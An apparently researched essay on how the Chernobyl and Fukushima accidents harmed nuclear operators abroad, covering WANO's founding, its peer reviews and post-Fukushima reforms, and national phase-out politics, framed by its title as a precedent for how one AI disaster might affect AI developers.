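# How the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents harmed nuclear operators in other countries, and whether an AI disaster would do the same to AI developers

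## The two accidents and what it means for operators to share a fate

Two nuclear power accidents have reached Level 7, the top of the international severity scale. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, and meltdowns began at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, on 11 March 2011. After each accident, governments in other countries closed reactors, stopped new ones or ordered expensive safety work. These measures affected operators (the companies or state bodies that run nuclear power plants) that had not caused either accident, some of them on the other side of the world. According to *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012), an event in one country generally alters the industry's prospects in others.

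Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that one careless developer of advanced AI could devastate its whole industry, and cites nuclear power as the precedent. The strength of that precedent depends on what happened to nuclear operators and why.

### The accidents

At Chernobyl, the staff of Unit 4 were testing whether the plant could power its own equipment if the outside supply failed. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but could not get the reactor back up to that level and went ahead at 200, with almost all the control rods pulled out of the core. As the turbine ran down, the pumps it powered slowed, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. The reactor's power rose, and around the moment of the emergency shutdown it surged and destroyed the reactor. Nobody knows for certain what began the surge, according to *The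 Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Radioactive material escaped for ten days. *Chernobyl's Legacy*, a joint assessment by the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-hit countries, puts the total at about 14,000 petabecquerels, half of it in noble gases. (A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.) Soviet authorities moved 116,000 people out in the spring and summer of 1986, and another 220,000 had to leave in later years. Acute radiation syndrome killed 28 emergency workers in 1986. An expert group projected up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, a figure the Forum heavily qualifies.

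Fukushima Daiichi belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's lines to the grid, and the tsunami that followed wrecked much of its backup power. The three reactors that had been running shut down as designed, but fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and without electricity the staff lost nearly every means of cooling it. The fuel in all three melted, and hydrogen explosions tore open reactor buildings. The government ordered people within 2 kilometres to leave on the first evening, and extended the order to 20 kilometres by the next. More than 100,000 people eventually left. According to the IAEA's 2015 assessment, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the plant released 100 to 400 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 7 to 20 of caesium-137, the two substances that matter most for health. Chernobyl had released 1,800 and 85 petabecquerels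 respectively. Most of the Fukushima release blew out over the Pacific, and doctors found no early radiation sickness in workers or the public. The earthquake and tsunami themselves killed more than 15,000 people.

Both accidents are nevertheless rated 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Chernobyl was rated retrospectively, because the scale dates only from 1990. Japanese regulators had first rated three of the Fukushima reactors separately at 5. On 12 April 2011, Japan's economy ministry (METI) provisionally raised the accident to 7 in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), and said the release was about a tenth of Chernobyl's. UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011) made the comparison in its headline, but the article also quoted an IAEA official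 who said the accidents were "very different", because Chernobyl's reactor had exploded at power and a graphite fire had then burned for days, carrying radioactivity high into the atmosphere.

A much smaller accident came before Chernobyl and Fukushima. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the control-room staff made things worse, and part of a reactor core melted, though hardly any radioactivity got out. A presidential commission found that the same kind of valve had failed eleven times before and that the industry had not shared that experience. In response, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. It inspects their plants, grades them in private and relies mostly on peer pressure. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after Chernobyl, is a worldwide copy of INPO.

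### What engineers elsewhere could learn from each

Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and ordinary water to carry off the heat. In most water-cooled reactors, water does both jobs, so the reaction weakens when the water boils away. Under the conditions on the night of the accident, boiling instead strengthened the reaction at Chernobyl, an effect called a positive void coefficient.

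The shutdown rods also had a fault. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons, and a column of water below the graphite. A rod lowered from its highest position pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the reaction there. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels, but the pressure from more than two would lift the 2,000-tonne cover.

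No other power reactors combine graphite and water in this way, according to *RBMK Reactors*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. A French or American operator could therefore truthfully say that its own plants could not fail as Unit 4 had, and many did. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes how nuclear professionals stressed the differences between the RBMK and Western reactors but also accepted the Soviet account, which put most of the blame on the people in the control room. The IAEA repeated that account in 1986 and withdrew part of it in 1992. Some of the supposed violations by the control-room staff had broken no rule. Engineers had also seen the rod fault in 1983 at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania, and the chief designer had promised a correction but made none. The revision did not weaken the argument that Western reactors were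 different, but it made every other RBMK look worse.

After Fukushima, operators abroad had fewer grounds for saying that their own plants were different. Fukushima's boiling water reactors were of a type used around the world, and they lost their electricity supply, which every plant needs. A storm could in principle do the same damage as the tsunami. In December 1999, a high tide, wind-driven waves and heavy rain together flooded the Le Blayais plant, on the Gironde estuary in France, and knocked out most of its power supplies and some of its safety pumps. Blandford and May write that after an accident, people outside the affected country tend to tell themselves that they do not build reactors like that, do not run them like that, and understand the physics involved. They argue that none of these reassurances was adequate after Fukushima.

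That goes slightly too far. Few plants stand on a coast exposed to tsunamis of that size, and some of the causes were specific to Japan. The IAEA found that responsibility for safety was spread across several bodies, that no rule required operators to reassess natural hazards periodically, and that almost everyone assumed a disaster on this scale could not happen. But the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that some of the factors were "not unique to Japan", and the flood at Le Blayais supports this. So Fukushima gave operators outside the Soviet Union a better technical reason to inspect their own plants than Chernobyl did, even though it released about a tenth as much radioactive material.

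### Shared fate, at home and abroad

Companies share a fate when an accident at one causes losses at others in the same industry that did nothing wrong. After Three Mile Island, American operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout takes from Joseph Rees's history of INPO. When the damaged plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to come out, other owners pressed for a settlement and got one.

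Accounts of what accidents do to an industry often conflate three situations. In one, an operator suffers abroad for its own accident. If a foreign government had cancelled a contract with TEPCO because of Fukushima, for example, no other operator would have shared TEPCO's fate.

Japan's other utilities had lost no reactor to a meltdown, yet nearly all of the country's reactors stood idle for several years, which is an example of operators sharing a fate within one country. US operators also shared a fate to some extent after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, cites a count of nearly 100 cancelled reactor orders. She also points out that construction starts worldwide had been dropping since 1977, so the accident cannot explain the whole slump.

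Cross-border shared fate means that an accident at one company's plant harms a company in another country. Italy's operator is an example, since Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. The cross-border case is the hardest of the three situations to explain. A government whose own regulator has just failed, as Japan's did, has reason to distrust every plant that regulator approved. But the Italian government had learned nothing new about its own inspectors from an explosion in Ukraine.

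A change of borders can also turn a domestic operator into a foreign one. Ignalina was a Soviet plant in 1986, so the repairs that Moscow ordered for all RBMKs after the accident were a case of shared fate within one country. After Lithuania became independent, any penalty on the plant for its resemblance to Chernobyl fell on a foreign operator.

Harm abroad comes in several forms, some much worse than others. The clearest is closure, where the operator loses a working plant, often with decades of income still ahead of it. Blocked construction causes less visible loss, because the company has only a plan and perhaps a site. Compulsory upgrades are harder to classify. After Fukushima, many countries required operators to add backup power and water supplies and strengthen plants against floods and earthquakes. In Europe, this followed formal "stress tests", which reassessed each plant against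 extreme events. The operator pays for the upgrades, but it also gets a safer plant if the weakness was real, and it might have had to pay anyway. The French utility EdF, for example, had already spent about €110 million raising dikes and sealing doors at its exposed sites because of a flood at one of its own plants in 1999.

The remaining form is the loss of public consent, which may never show up in a law. Csereklyei writes of "latent" decisions, in which the legal and economic conditions for nuclear power get worse and permits become harder to obtain without any government announcement. An operator can lose a great deal this way, even if the loss can't be traced to a specific date.

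### How the harm travels

Fallout is the most literal way an accident reaches other countries. After Chernobyl, more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe received caesium-137 above the level that the Chernobyl Forum uses to mark contaminated land. Over 70 percent of that area was in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, and the rest was in other European countries. Reindeer meat in Finland and Norway showed high levels of caesium, and nearly twenty years later, farmers in some uplands of Western Europe were still taking measures to keep it out of their animals. People in these places had a direct reason to think about reactors, including nearby ones that had leaked nothing. Finland halted construction after Chernobyl and started no new reactor until 2005. Fallout was plausibly part of the reason, but the sequence of events alone does not prove it. Csereklyei concludes only that an accident's effect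 will "possibly" last longer in the regions it contaminates.

Fallout from Fukushima cannot explain the harm to operators abroad after 2011, including those in Germany, which returned to an early phase-out of its reactors. Sensitive instruments detected traces of radioactivity as far away as Europe and North America, but the IAEA judged the effect on background radiation negligible.

Doubt about a shared design has a firmer technical basis, and Ignalina is again the clearest case. The other RBMKs had the same control rods and the same void coefficient as Chernobyl's Unit 4. Soviet engineers refitted them with extra neutron absorbers, more highly enriched fuel, redesigned rods that went in within 12 seconds, and a separate fast shutdown system. By 1992, when the plants were spread over three independent countries, foreign experts were examining them too. This kind of doubt is limited to particular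 machines, so engineers can in principle settle it by fixing them, and it should not affect an operator with a different reactor.

General distrust of nuclear power can harm the operators of any type of reactor. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl Ten Years On* (1995) opens by observing that the accident "completely changed the public's perception of nuclear risk", though most of the public lived nowhere near an RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. Psychological research suggests one reason. Paul Slovic found in 1987 that people rated nuclear power as both dreaded and unknown, a danger that nobody controls and that reaches future generations, while experts rated it very differently. The type of reactor hardly matters to someone who sees nuclear power that way. Italy is a fairly clear example. It had no working reactors whose design people could doubt, and it received negligible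 fallout from Fukushima, but it still reconsidered its planned return to nuclear power after the accident.

Lastly, people who already opposed nuclear power, or who needed a way out of a political difficulty, can use a foreign accident to their advantage. Trout notes that the major accidents fuelled successful anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland. The best-documented example is Sweden after Three Mile Island, where the Liberal government called a referendum on nuclear power with the Social Democrats' support, and the country resolved to phase it out by 2010. Daniel Nohrstedt, whose research Csereklyei summarises, concluded that there would have been no referendum without the American accident, but that the parties held it because of their image and short-term interests. Seven years after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl put the Swedish government under immense public pressure to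 close the plants sooner, but it did not decide to do so.

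## The view that an accident anywhere harms every operator, and the founding of WANO

Italy closed its nuclear plants after Chernobyl, although its operator had done nothing wrong. According to the founding history of WANO, the nuclear industry's association of operators, operators were wrong to think they could look after safety within their own companies and countries, because Chernobyl "made it clear that an event at one plant impacted every plant".

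### The industry's argument

Industry leaders usually compress the argument into a sentence like that one, but it needs four premises:

1. After an accident, the public and governments judge nuclear power as a whole, and do not separate the operator that failed from those that did not.
2. An accident-free operator can therefore lose reactors, permits or money through somebody else's failure.
3. The next accident is most likely to happen at a badly run plant, which may well be in another country.
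4. Operators can find and correct weaknesses at one another's plants, because they know the work and will talk frankly to colleagues in private.

If all this is true, a French utility has a selfish reason to lend its engineers to a plant in Ukraine.

After Chernobyl, Western nuclear professionals insisted that their reactors were different. An operator could believe this and still expect voters to ignore the difference and lump all operators together.

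It is harder to know in advance which plants are badly run. At a WANO general meeting in Berlin some years before Fukushima, Rolf Gullberg, chair of the association's Paris centre, reminded members of "severe incidents" at plants including Sizewell B in Britain and Philippsburg in Germany, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Neither country had a reputation for careless operators, so a scheme that covered only plants with bad reputations would have missed both.

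The main scholarly support for the industry's case is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Rees describes how poor safety was at American plants before Three Mile Island, and how INPO then became a major force for improving it. He argues, against the conventional wisdom, that an industry can regulate itself remarkably well through what he calls "communitarian regulation". But his evidence comes only from the United States, where all operators answered to the same national regulator, to which he devotes a chapter. The book supports the premise that operators who fear a common penalty can police one another, but it does not show that the penalty crosses borders or that the policing works between companies under different governments.

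A 2021 essay on the news site Common Dreams draws a different lesson from the industry's, using the aphorism that "a nuclear accident anywhere is an accident everywhere" to warn against national complacency. It adds that shared accountability should not dilute each organisation's own. The industry's version carries that risk, since an operator that can count on others' concern for its plant may feel less need to worry about it.

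### From Paris to Moscow

Zack Pate, who ran INPO and later chaired WANO, described its founding to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (*Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators*, transcript, 2002). In 1987, a little more than a year after Chernobyl, top executives from 29 countries met in Paris, and nearly all of them agreed that they needed an international safety organisation. WANO's first chairman was Lord (Walter) Marshall, head of the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that generated power for England and Wales.

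The founders signed WANO's charter in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Organisers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* said that nearly all of the roughly 150 nuclear plant operators, in 31 countries, had come to sign. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," Marshall told them. According to the newspaper, WANO was meant to prevent accidents and improve the industry's public image. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that in practice this meant faster exchange of information about reactors, a shared database and direct contact between the staff of different plants.

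Governments stayed out of WANO. Hansard (1989), the official record of Britain's Parliament, shows that the energy department sent nobody to the launch and that its minister told Parliament WANO was independent of government. It also records that three weeks after the launch, Marshall and Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, signed an agreement to exchange technical reports and reviews of operating experience.

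The founders gave WANO regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and only a small coordinating office in London. This made it easier for Cold War rivals to join. A Soviet plant did not have to accept an American or British inspectorate, because it dealt mainly with the Moscow centre, whose members ran the same kinds of reactor. Operators could choose their centre, and often chose by technology. Romania joined Atlanta because it had bought a Canadian reactor, and China joined both Paris and Tokyo. India and Pakistan belonged to the same two centres as each other. Pate told the NRC that the regional structure had been "invaluable" in getting past differences of language and culture. He also admitted that London had little power over the regions, which sometimes filled review teams with their own people.

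WANO admitted operators that other countries distrusted. Iran joined in March 2002, while it was building its Bushehr plant. Pate said that WANO had no influence on whether a country built a reactor, but wanted to help it run the reactor safely. This policy follows from the industry's argument, because keeping a risky operator out would not protect the others from its accidents.

### How a peer review works

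WANO did not inspect plants at first. Its members accepted peer review (inspection of a plant by experienced staff from other operators) only slowly, after two trial reviews in each region in 1992 and 1993, the first of them at Paks in Hungary. Reviews were still voluntary when Pate spoke in 2002. They became mandatory in the middle of that decade, at a rate of one every six years, according to WANO's thirtieth-anniversary timeline (WANO, 2019). In 2010 WANO told its members that every commercial plant in the world had been reviewed, a goal Pate had hoped to reach by 2005.

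Pate thought that about half of the benefit of a review might come from the plant's own preparations before the reviewers arrive. The regional centre puts together the team, mostly from its own members. At Loviisa, a Soviet-designed plant in Finland, about nine of some 16 reviewers came from the Moscow centre's area, including Russia, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Ukraine. Four or five came from other European operators, two from the Atlanta centre and one from Tokyo. Most of the reviewers spoke Russian, so the team worked in Russian, with interpreters for the others, but wrote the final report in English.

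At the plant, the reviewers watch people work and read technical documents. They compare what they find with WANO's *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, a common standard for all types of reactor. In July 2026 a 13-person team finished a two-week review of the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear plant in the Russian Arctic. The review included management, maintenance, engineering support, radiation protection and emergency preparedness, according to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026). A review ends with an exit meeting and a report on the plant's strengths and "areas for improvement". The reviewers also take home ideas for their own plants, which Pate counted among the main benefits.

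The report stays within WANO and is never made public, although an operator may show it to its national regulator. Pate believed that many did, perhaps most. WANO's leaders argue that reviews would not work if they were public. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," the chairman Jacques Régaldo told the journalist Will Dalrymple in 2013. But Vladimir Asmolov, WANO's president in 2012, wanted to publish the reviews.

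Régaldo was probably right about what people say to reviewers, but secrecy also leaves the public without a good way to tell operators apart, which is one reason it may judge them all together. WANO holds the best information in the world on which plants are well run, and keeps it from the people whose distrust its members fear. Operators can still advertise a good result, and outsiders have no report to check it against. After the 2026 review of the floating plant, the Russian state company Rosatom announced that the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022, and the plant's director ranked it among the best in Russia.

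### What WANO can do to an operator that ignores it

WANO cannot fine an operator or close a reactor. The IAEA describes it as "not a regulatory body", with no direct link to governments. Ordinarily, it relies on comparing plants' performance. Plants submit figures such as unplanned losses of output, radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents, and managers can see which quarter of the world's plants theirs falls into. Pate said that managers whose plants were near the bottom worked hard to improve their ranking, and often asked better plants for advice without WANO prompting them.

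His figures give this some support. The score of the lowest quarter of plants on a combined index of the indicators rose from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001. But operators supplied the data themselves, and the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, told Pate that regulators from other countries suspected manipulation of such indicators. Pate answered that WANO had found errors but no case that looked deliberate. A larger problem is that nearly every operator belonged to WANO, so nobody can compare its members with similar plants outside it. National regulators and experience may have produced much of the improvement.

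When private pressure fails, WANO can inform governments and the IAEA. Pate knew of one occasion when it did so, early in his chairmanship, which began in 1997. Reviewers had found "really troublesome situations" at Unit 3 of Chernobyl, which was still running next to the wrecked Unit 4. WANO's governing board asked the operator to give the IAEA a summary of the reviewers' report, and informed the safety representatives of the G7 countries. One result was a letter from the US vice president, Al Gore, urging Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to make improvements.

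After Fukushima, WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, proposed making this kind of disclosure a regular penalty. WANO would no longer owe confidentiality to an operator that made no progress on the weaknesses reviewers had flagged, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), a summary of Stricker's interview with the journal Nature. That October, *WANO expands scope of activities*, a news item reposted by Michele Kearney (2011), reported that members had agreed to "sanctions" for non-compliance, apparently with the new rules on reviews. It is unclear what became of these sanctions. Neither WANO's 2012 list of its main changes nor its chief executive's 2018 account of the completed reforms includes a sanction or any lifting of confidentiality.

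Expulsion would be a poor threat in any case, because an expelled operator would keep running its reactors and the other members would lose access to the plant that worried them most.

### Fukushima's operator was a member

None of this prevented the Fukushima accident. TEPCO belonged to WANO, like every other commercial operator, and by then WANO had reviewed every nuclear station in the world. Five months later, WANO's managing director, George Felgate, asked students in a lecture, "Did WANO fail?" (*Post-Fukushima WANO*, 2011).

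Much of what he showed them suggested that it had at least been slack. Twenty-one stations had missed the target of a review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. About 30 reactors never reported events to the other members. Sixty-two percent of the most important events in 2010 were directly related to experience WANO had already circulated. Performance had levelled off over the previous five years, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of plants had not closed.

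Felgate also listed earlier warnings about natural hazards, under the heading "Should We Have Been Better Prepared?" They included the 1999 flood at Le Blayais, the 2004 tsunami at the Madras plant in India and the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant.

In October 2011, World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported WANO's official position that the accident "was not a failure of WANO", though it had revealed gaps in how the association dealt with emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and, to some extent, design. That position has some merit, because WANO's reviewers looked at how people ran a plant, and a plant with careful staff can still be built too low above the sea. Japan's regulators were responsible for approving or rejecting the design.

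But WANO already knew about the gap. Pate had told the NRC nine years earlier that reviewers took "only a minimal look" at whether a plant's design was adequate, and that they should do more. In the April 2011 interview, Stricker went further than the official statement and conceded that the industry had been overconfident. He said WANO had applied the lessons of past accidents to the running of reactors but not yet to their design. Three reactors had melted down at Fukushima, but he said safety reviews often assumed that only one on a site would fail at a time.

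The Fukushima accident therefore undermines the premise that operators can find one another's weaknesses, since they had found only the kind they were looking for. It makes the rest of the industry's case look stronger, because operators on other continents had to answer for an accident at a plant in Japan.

On 17 March 2011, six days after the earthquake, WANO told every member to check how its plants would cope with floods, a total loss of power and accidents worse than they were designed for. The operators of every commercial reactor outside TEPCO's two Fukushima plants replied. The most common gap, with 218 entries in WANO's count, was equipment that staff would need in an earthquake but that nobody had certified to survive one. Another 203 entries concerned emergency procedures that were missing or needed work. Within months, WANO had got operators that had not had an accident to admit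 such faults to one another.

### The reforms

WANO's governing board set up a commission of 14 senior executives under Tom Mitchell, the head of Ontario Power Generation in Canada. Members approved its recommendations unanimously at a meeting in Shenzhen, China, on 25 October 2011, and WANO turned them into 12 projects. Its chief executive, Peter Prozesky, described the results in Nuclear Engineering International in 2018. The main changes were these:

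| Subject | Before Fukushima | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Plant reviews | Every six years, with some long delays | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
| Company headquarters | No regular review | A corporate review every six years |
| Grading | Only for members who asked | A grade from 1 (best) to 5 with each plant review |
| Emergency preparedness | Not a core subject of reviews | Part of the regular review |
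| WANO's role in an emergency | Not clearly defined | A support plan, with staff on call at each regional centre |
| Design | A minimal look | How the operator manages design, but not the design itself |

Corporate reviews examine how decisions at headquarters affect safety, which a visit to a single plant may not reveal. By 2018, every member had hosted at least one corporate review. To do the extra work, WANO planned to expand its staff from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400. Reporting also improved, and Régaldo told Dalrymple that by 2013 every reactor was reporting events, which some had never done before.

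WANO's work was weakest on plant design. It had set out to examine whether plants could withstand the hazards at their sites, and Dalrymple reported in 2013 that the project was "proving tricky". According to Prozesky's article, reviewers now ask whether an operator knows who is responsible for its plant's design and properly controls changes to it, but WANO does not evaluate the design or recommend alterations. A review today might notice that nobody at a coastal plant had reconsidered the flood risk for years, but it would not assess whether the sea wall was high enough.

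WANO is also moving from relying mainly on full reviews every four years to more regular contact with members, as Mitchell explained in 2025 in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. This should reveal problems sooner, but outsiders will find the results no easier to judge.

### Whether fear is enough without a regulator

Careful operators fear that an accident anywhere would hurt them too, which gives them a reason to help careless ones. Careless operators have much less reason to change, because they keep the savings from cutting corners while other companies bear most of the losses that their accidents would cause abroad, so somebody has to make them act as if those losses were their own.

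The Kori plant in South Korea shows how little fear alone can do. In February 2012, less than a year after Fukushima, Kori 1 lost all AC power for 12 minutes and reactor cooling for 19. The reactor was already shut down for refuelling, and its water warmed by about 20 degrees. The station manager hid the event from the regulator and his own company's headquarters, according to the 2012 version of George Felgate's lecture *Post-Fukushima WANO*. In a survey that May, only 23 percent of the plant's staff answered positively when asked whether safety was the overriding priority. The company that ran Kori had an executive on WANO's post-Fukushima commission. Its leaders may have sincerely believed in the industry's common interest, but that belief did not reach the station manager, who had to decide whether to report the event.

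In the United States, where Rees found self-regulation working, the industry's body, INPO, operates alongside a strong regulator, the NRC. NRC staff can read INPO's reports at the plants, and during the 1990s several American reactors stood idle for long periods because of design faults. An INPO official once advised NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan that if the two bodies disagreed about a plant, he should believe whichever rated it worse. The NRC wrote the country's latest safety report to other governments, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), with INPO.

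Peer pressure sometimes achieves what a regulator cannot. McGaffigan recalled that the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison had disregarded the NRC's watch lists, and that a letter from INPO to the company's board in about 1998 had "a profound effect". But the board knew that the NRC was also monitoring the company and could close its plants. An insurer can also penalize badly rated operators by charging them more. WANO's published reforms do not link its grades to the price of insurance.

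WANO therefore depends on national regulators, and Pate told the NRC that in some countries, which he did not name, they lacked independence or authority. Blandford and May likewise argue that learning from serious accidents requires regulators who are independent of politics. WANO's reviews did not make up for the gaps in Japan's regulation before 2011. WANO has the weakest regulatory backing in the countries where, on its own theory, operators elsewhere most need it to be effective.

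### Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put the home countries of two founding WANO members at war. Ukraine's plants had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989. On 31 March, WANO's board moved the Ukrainian operator Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). Energoatom had already agreed in October 2019 that Paris would handle its reviews from 2022, as World Nuclear News reported in *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*, so the move was not simply a result of the war. The Chernobyl plant, which Russian troops had occupied for about five weeks, changed centres in July, by its own account in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

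Russia's operators stayed in WANO, and in 2026 WANO's website still listed the head of Rosenergoatom, which runs the country's nuclear plants, on its governing board. Reviews in Russia also continue, as the visit to the floating plant shows. World Nuclear News said only that the team came from the Moscow centre, so it is unclear whether Western staff still take part in Russian reviews as they did at Loviisa.

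WANO has made it a principle to keep both Russian and Ukrainian plants in the organization. In a September 2024 resolution, it undertook to ensure "that no member nuclear power station becomes isolated" from the industry (WANO, 2024). It promised support to Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant under Russian occupation, and to Kursk, a Russian plant close to the fighting. It called the military activity around them an unacceptable risk and appealed to "all parties", without blaming either government. WANO credited the IAEA with the expert teams stationed at Zaporizhzhia, but was much less specific about what it would do there itself.

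Many Ukrainians will find that neutrality hard to accept, but it follows from the operators' reason for founding WANO. Russia still runs RBMKs, including some at Kursk. Expelling their operator would have cut those reactors off from foreign advice without protecting anyone from an accident there. The war also poses a danger that peer review cannot prevent, since good practice in the control room will not stop an army from shelling a power line.

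WANO's stated position has hardly changed since 1989. In its April 2026 statement for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, WANO (2026) repeated that an event at any one plant "affects the entire industry". It also said that the margin of safety had improved since the accident, and named military activity as a risk to plants in some regions, including the area around Chernobyl. In late September TEPCO co-hosted WANO's general meeting in Tokyo. More than 400 people from 38 countries attended, and the discussion covered new reactors and using AI to monitor performance, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026).

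## The view that national politics and costs decide which operators are punished

WANO's claim that an event at one plant affects every operator is hard to reconcile with what happened in Italy and France after Chernobyl. Italy's state utility, Enel, lost its reactors after a referendum in 1987. The French utility EdF kept its reactors and started building two more at Civaux, in 1988 and 1991. Neither company ran an RBMK, both countries received fallout, and both imported most of their oil and gas. Since the accident was the same for both companies, domestic conditions must explain the different outcomes.

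Nuclear power was controversial before any of the famous accidents. It dominated Sweden's election campaign in 1976 and went to a referendum in Austria in 1978, according to Holmberg and Hedberg's *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (2013). Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a finished plant at Zwentendorf, which has never operated. The economics of nuclear power had also worsened. In *Nuclear Power Worldwide* (2020), Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues date the decline in new construction from 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. They consider nuclear power uncompetitive even without the cost of dismantling plants and storing waste.

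If this view is right, an accident abroad mostly gives governments an opportunity to act on reasons they already had. An operator's losses then depend on how much influence its opponents have in its own country and whether its plants make money.

### Italy's two referendums

In November 1987, Italians voted on payments to municipalities that accepted power plants, the state's right to overrule local councils that refused them, and Enel's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Large majorities voted to abolish all three. Closing the country's reactors was not on the ballot, but the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole, abandoned a plant under construction at Montalto di Castro, and by 1990 had shut the last reactors for good. Another government could have read the same result more narrowly. One of the four reactors that Italy is usually said to have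 given up, Garigliano, had been idle since 1978.

Fukushima did not cause Italy's second referendum either. Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to return to nuclear power, an opposition party collected signatures to stop it, and the Constitutional Court approved the referendum question in January 2011, two months before the tsunami. About 94 percent of voters that June opposed the return.

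The accident probably did affect the turnout. Such a referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate votes. Every one since 1995 had fallen short, but this time about 55 percent voted. Some voters came for other questions on the same ballot, about water privatisation and a law that let Berlusconi put off his trials, so nobody can say how much of the turnout was due to Fukushima.

### What eleven governments decided

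| Country | After Chernobyl | After Fukushima | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Closed its plants after the 1987 referendum | Voters blocked a planned return in June 2011 | Partly reversed: a law of September 2026 tells the government to write rules for new reactors, but authorises none |
| Sweden | Kept its existing plan to phase out nuclear power by 2010 | Kept a 2010 law that allowed replacement reactors | Reversed: a 2023 law allows plants on new sites |
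| Finland | Shelved a fifth reactor; parliament rejected one in 1993 | Kept its 2010 approvals for two more, though companies built neither | Reversed in 2002; the fifth reactor entered regular service in 2023 |
| France | Kept building | Passed a law in 2015 to cut nuclear power to half of electricity | Reversed: parliament repealed the target in 2023 |
| Belgium | Dropped an eighth reactor in 1988; passed a phase-out law in 2003 | Confirmed the 2003 law | Reversed in May 2025, but five of seven reactors have closed |
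| Switzerland | Voters imposed a ten-year ban on new plants in 1990 | Decided in 2011 to build no more; voters approved a ban in 2017 | Ban still in force; a vote on lifting it is due in February 2027 |
| Taiwan | Kept its six reactors; a further plant stayed on hold | Ruled out longer licences in 2011, then set 2025 as the end date | Voters rejected the phase-out in November 2026; no reactor is running yet |
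| South Korea | Kept building | Kept building until a new president announced a phase-out in 2017 | Reversed in 2022 |
| China | Kept building its first plants | Stopped approving new plants in March 2011 | Reversed in October 2012 |
| India | Ordered two Soviet reactors in 1988 | Carried on, despite protests | No phase-out to reverse |
| Russia | (The accident was the Soviet Union's own) | Carried on | No phase-out to reverse |

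India's order is the most striking example. Its government chose to buy reactors from the Soviet Union less than three years after Chernobyl, though of a different design from the RBMK that exploded there.

Several phase-outs also came so long after an accident that they are hard to explain as reactions to it. Belgium passed its phase-out law 17 years after Chernobyl and eight years before Fukushima. South Korea's phase-out came six years after Fukushima. Its president cited the accident as one of his reasons, but his two predecessors had known the same facts and kept building reactors.

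### Why some governments acted and others did not

Most of the countries that restricted nuclear power already had an anti-nuclear movement. France had one too. In 1977, tens of thousands of people marched against the fast reactor at Creys-Malville, and one protester died. But the French movement lacked a way to force a decision.

Italian and Swiss opponents could collect signatures and demand a referendum. Belgium's Greens joined the government in 1999 and got their phase-out law four years later. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), anti-nuclear since its foundation in 1986, won both the presidency and the legislature in 2016. In France, the Socialists made a pact with the Greens before the 2012 election, and the target for cutting nuclear power followed in 2015. This explanation fits the table best, although such a pattern is easy to find afterwards in so few countries. Joining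 the government also did not guarantee that opponents would succeed. Finland's Greens were in the coalition when parliament approved a fifth reactor in 2002, and they could respond only by resigning.

An upcoming election explains less about which operators are punished. Finland held one five weeks after Fukushima, and the new government refused to consider further reactors but left the two existing approvals in place. Most democracies vote every four or five years, so several will have an election within a year of any accident, regardless of what they then decide about nuclear power.

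Countries that depend on imported energy might be expected to protect their reactors, but not all of them have. Two statistical studies that Csereklyei summarises found that such countries were more likely to build nuclear plants in the first place. France and South Korea fit this pattern, but Italy and Taiwan relied heavily on imported fuel and gave up nuclear power anyway.

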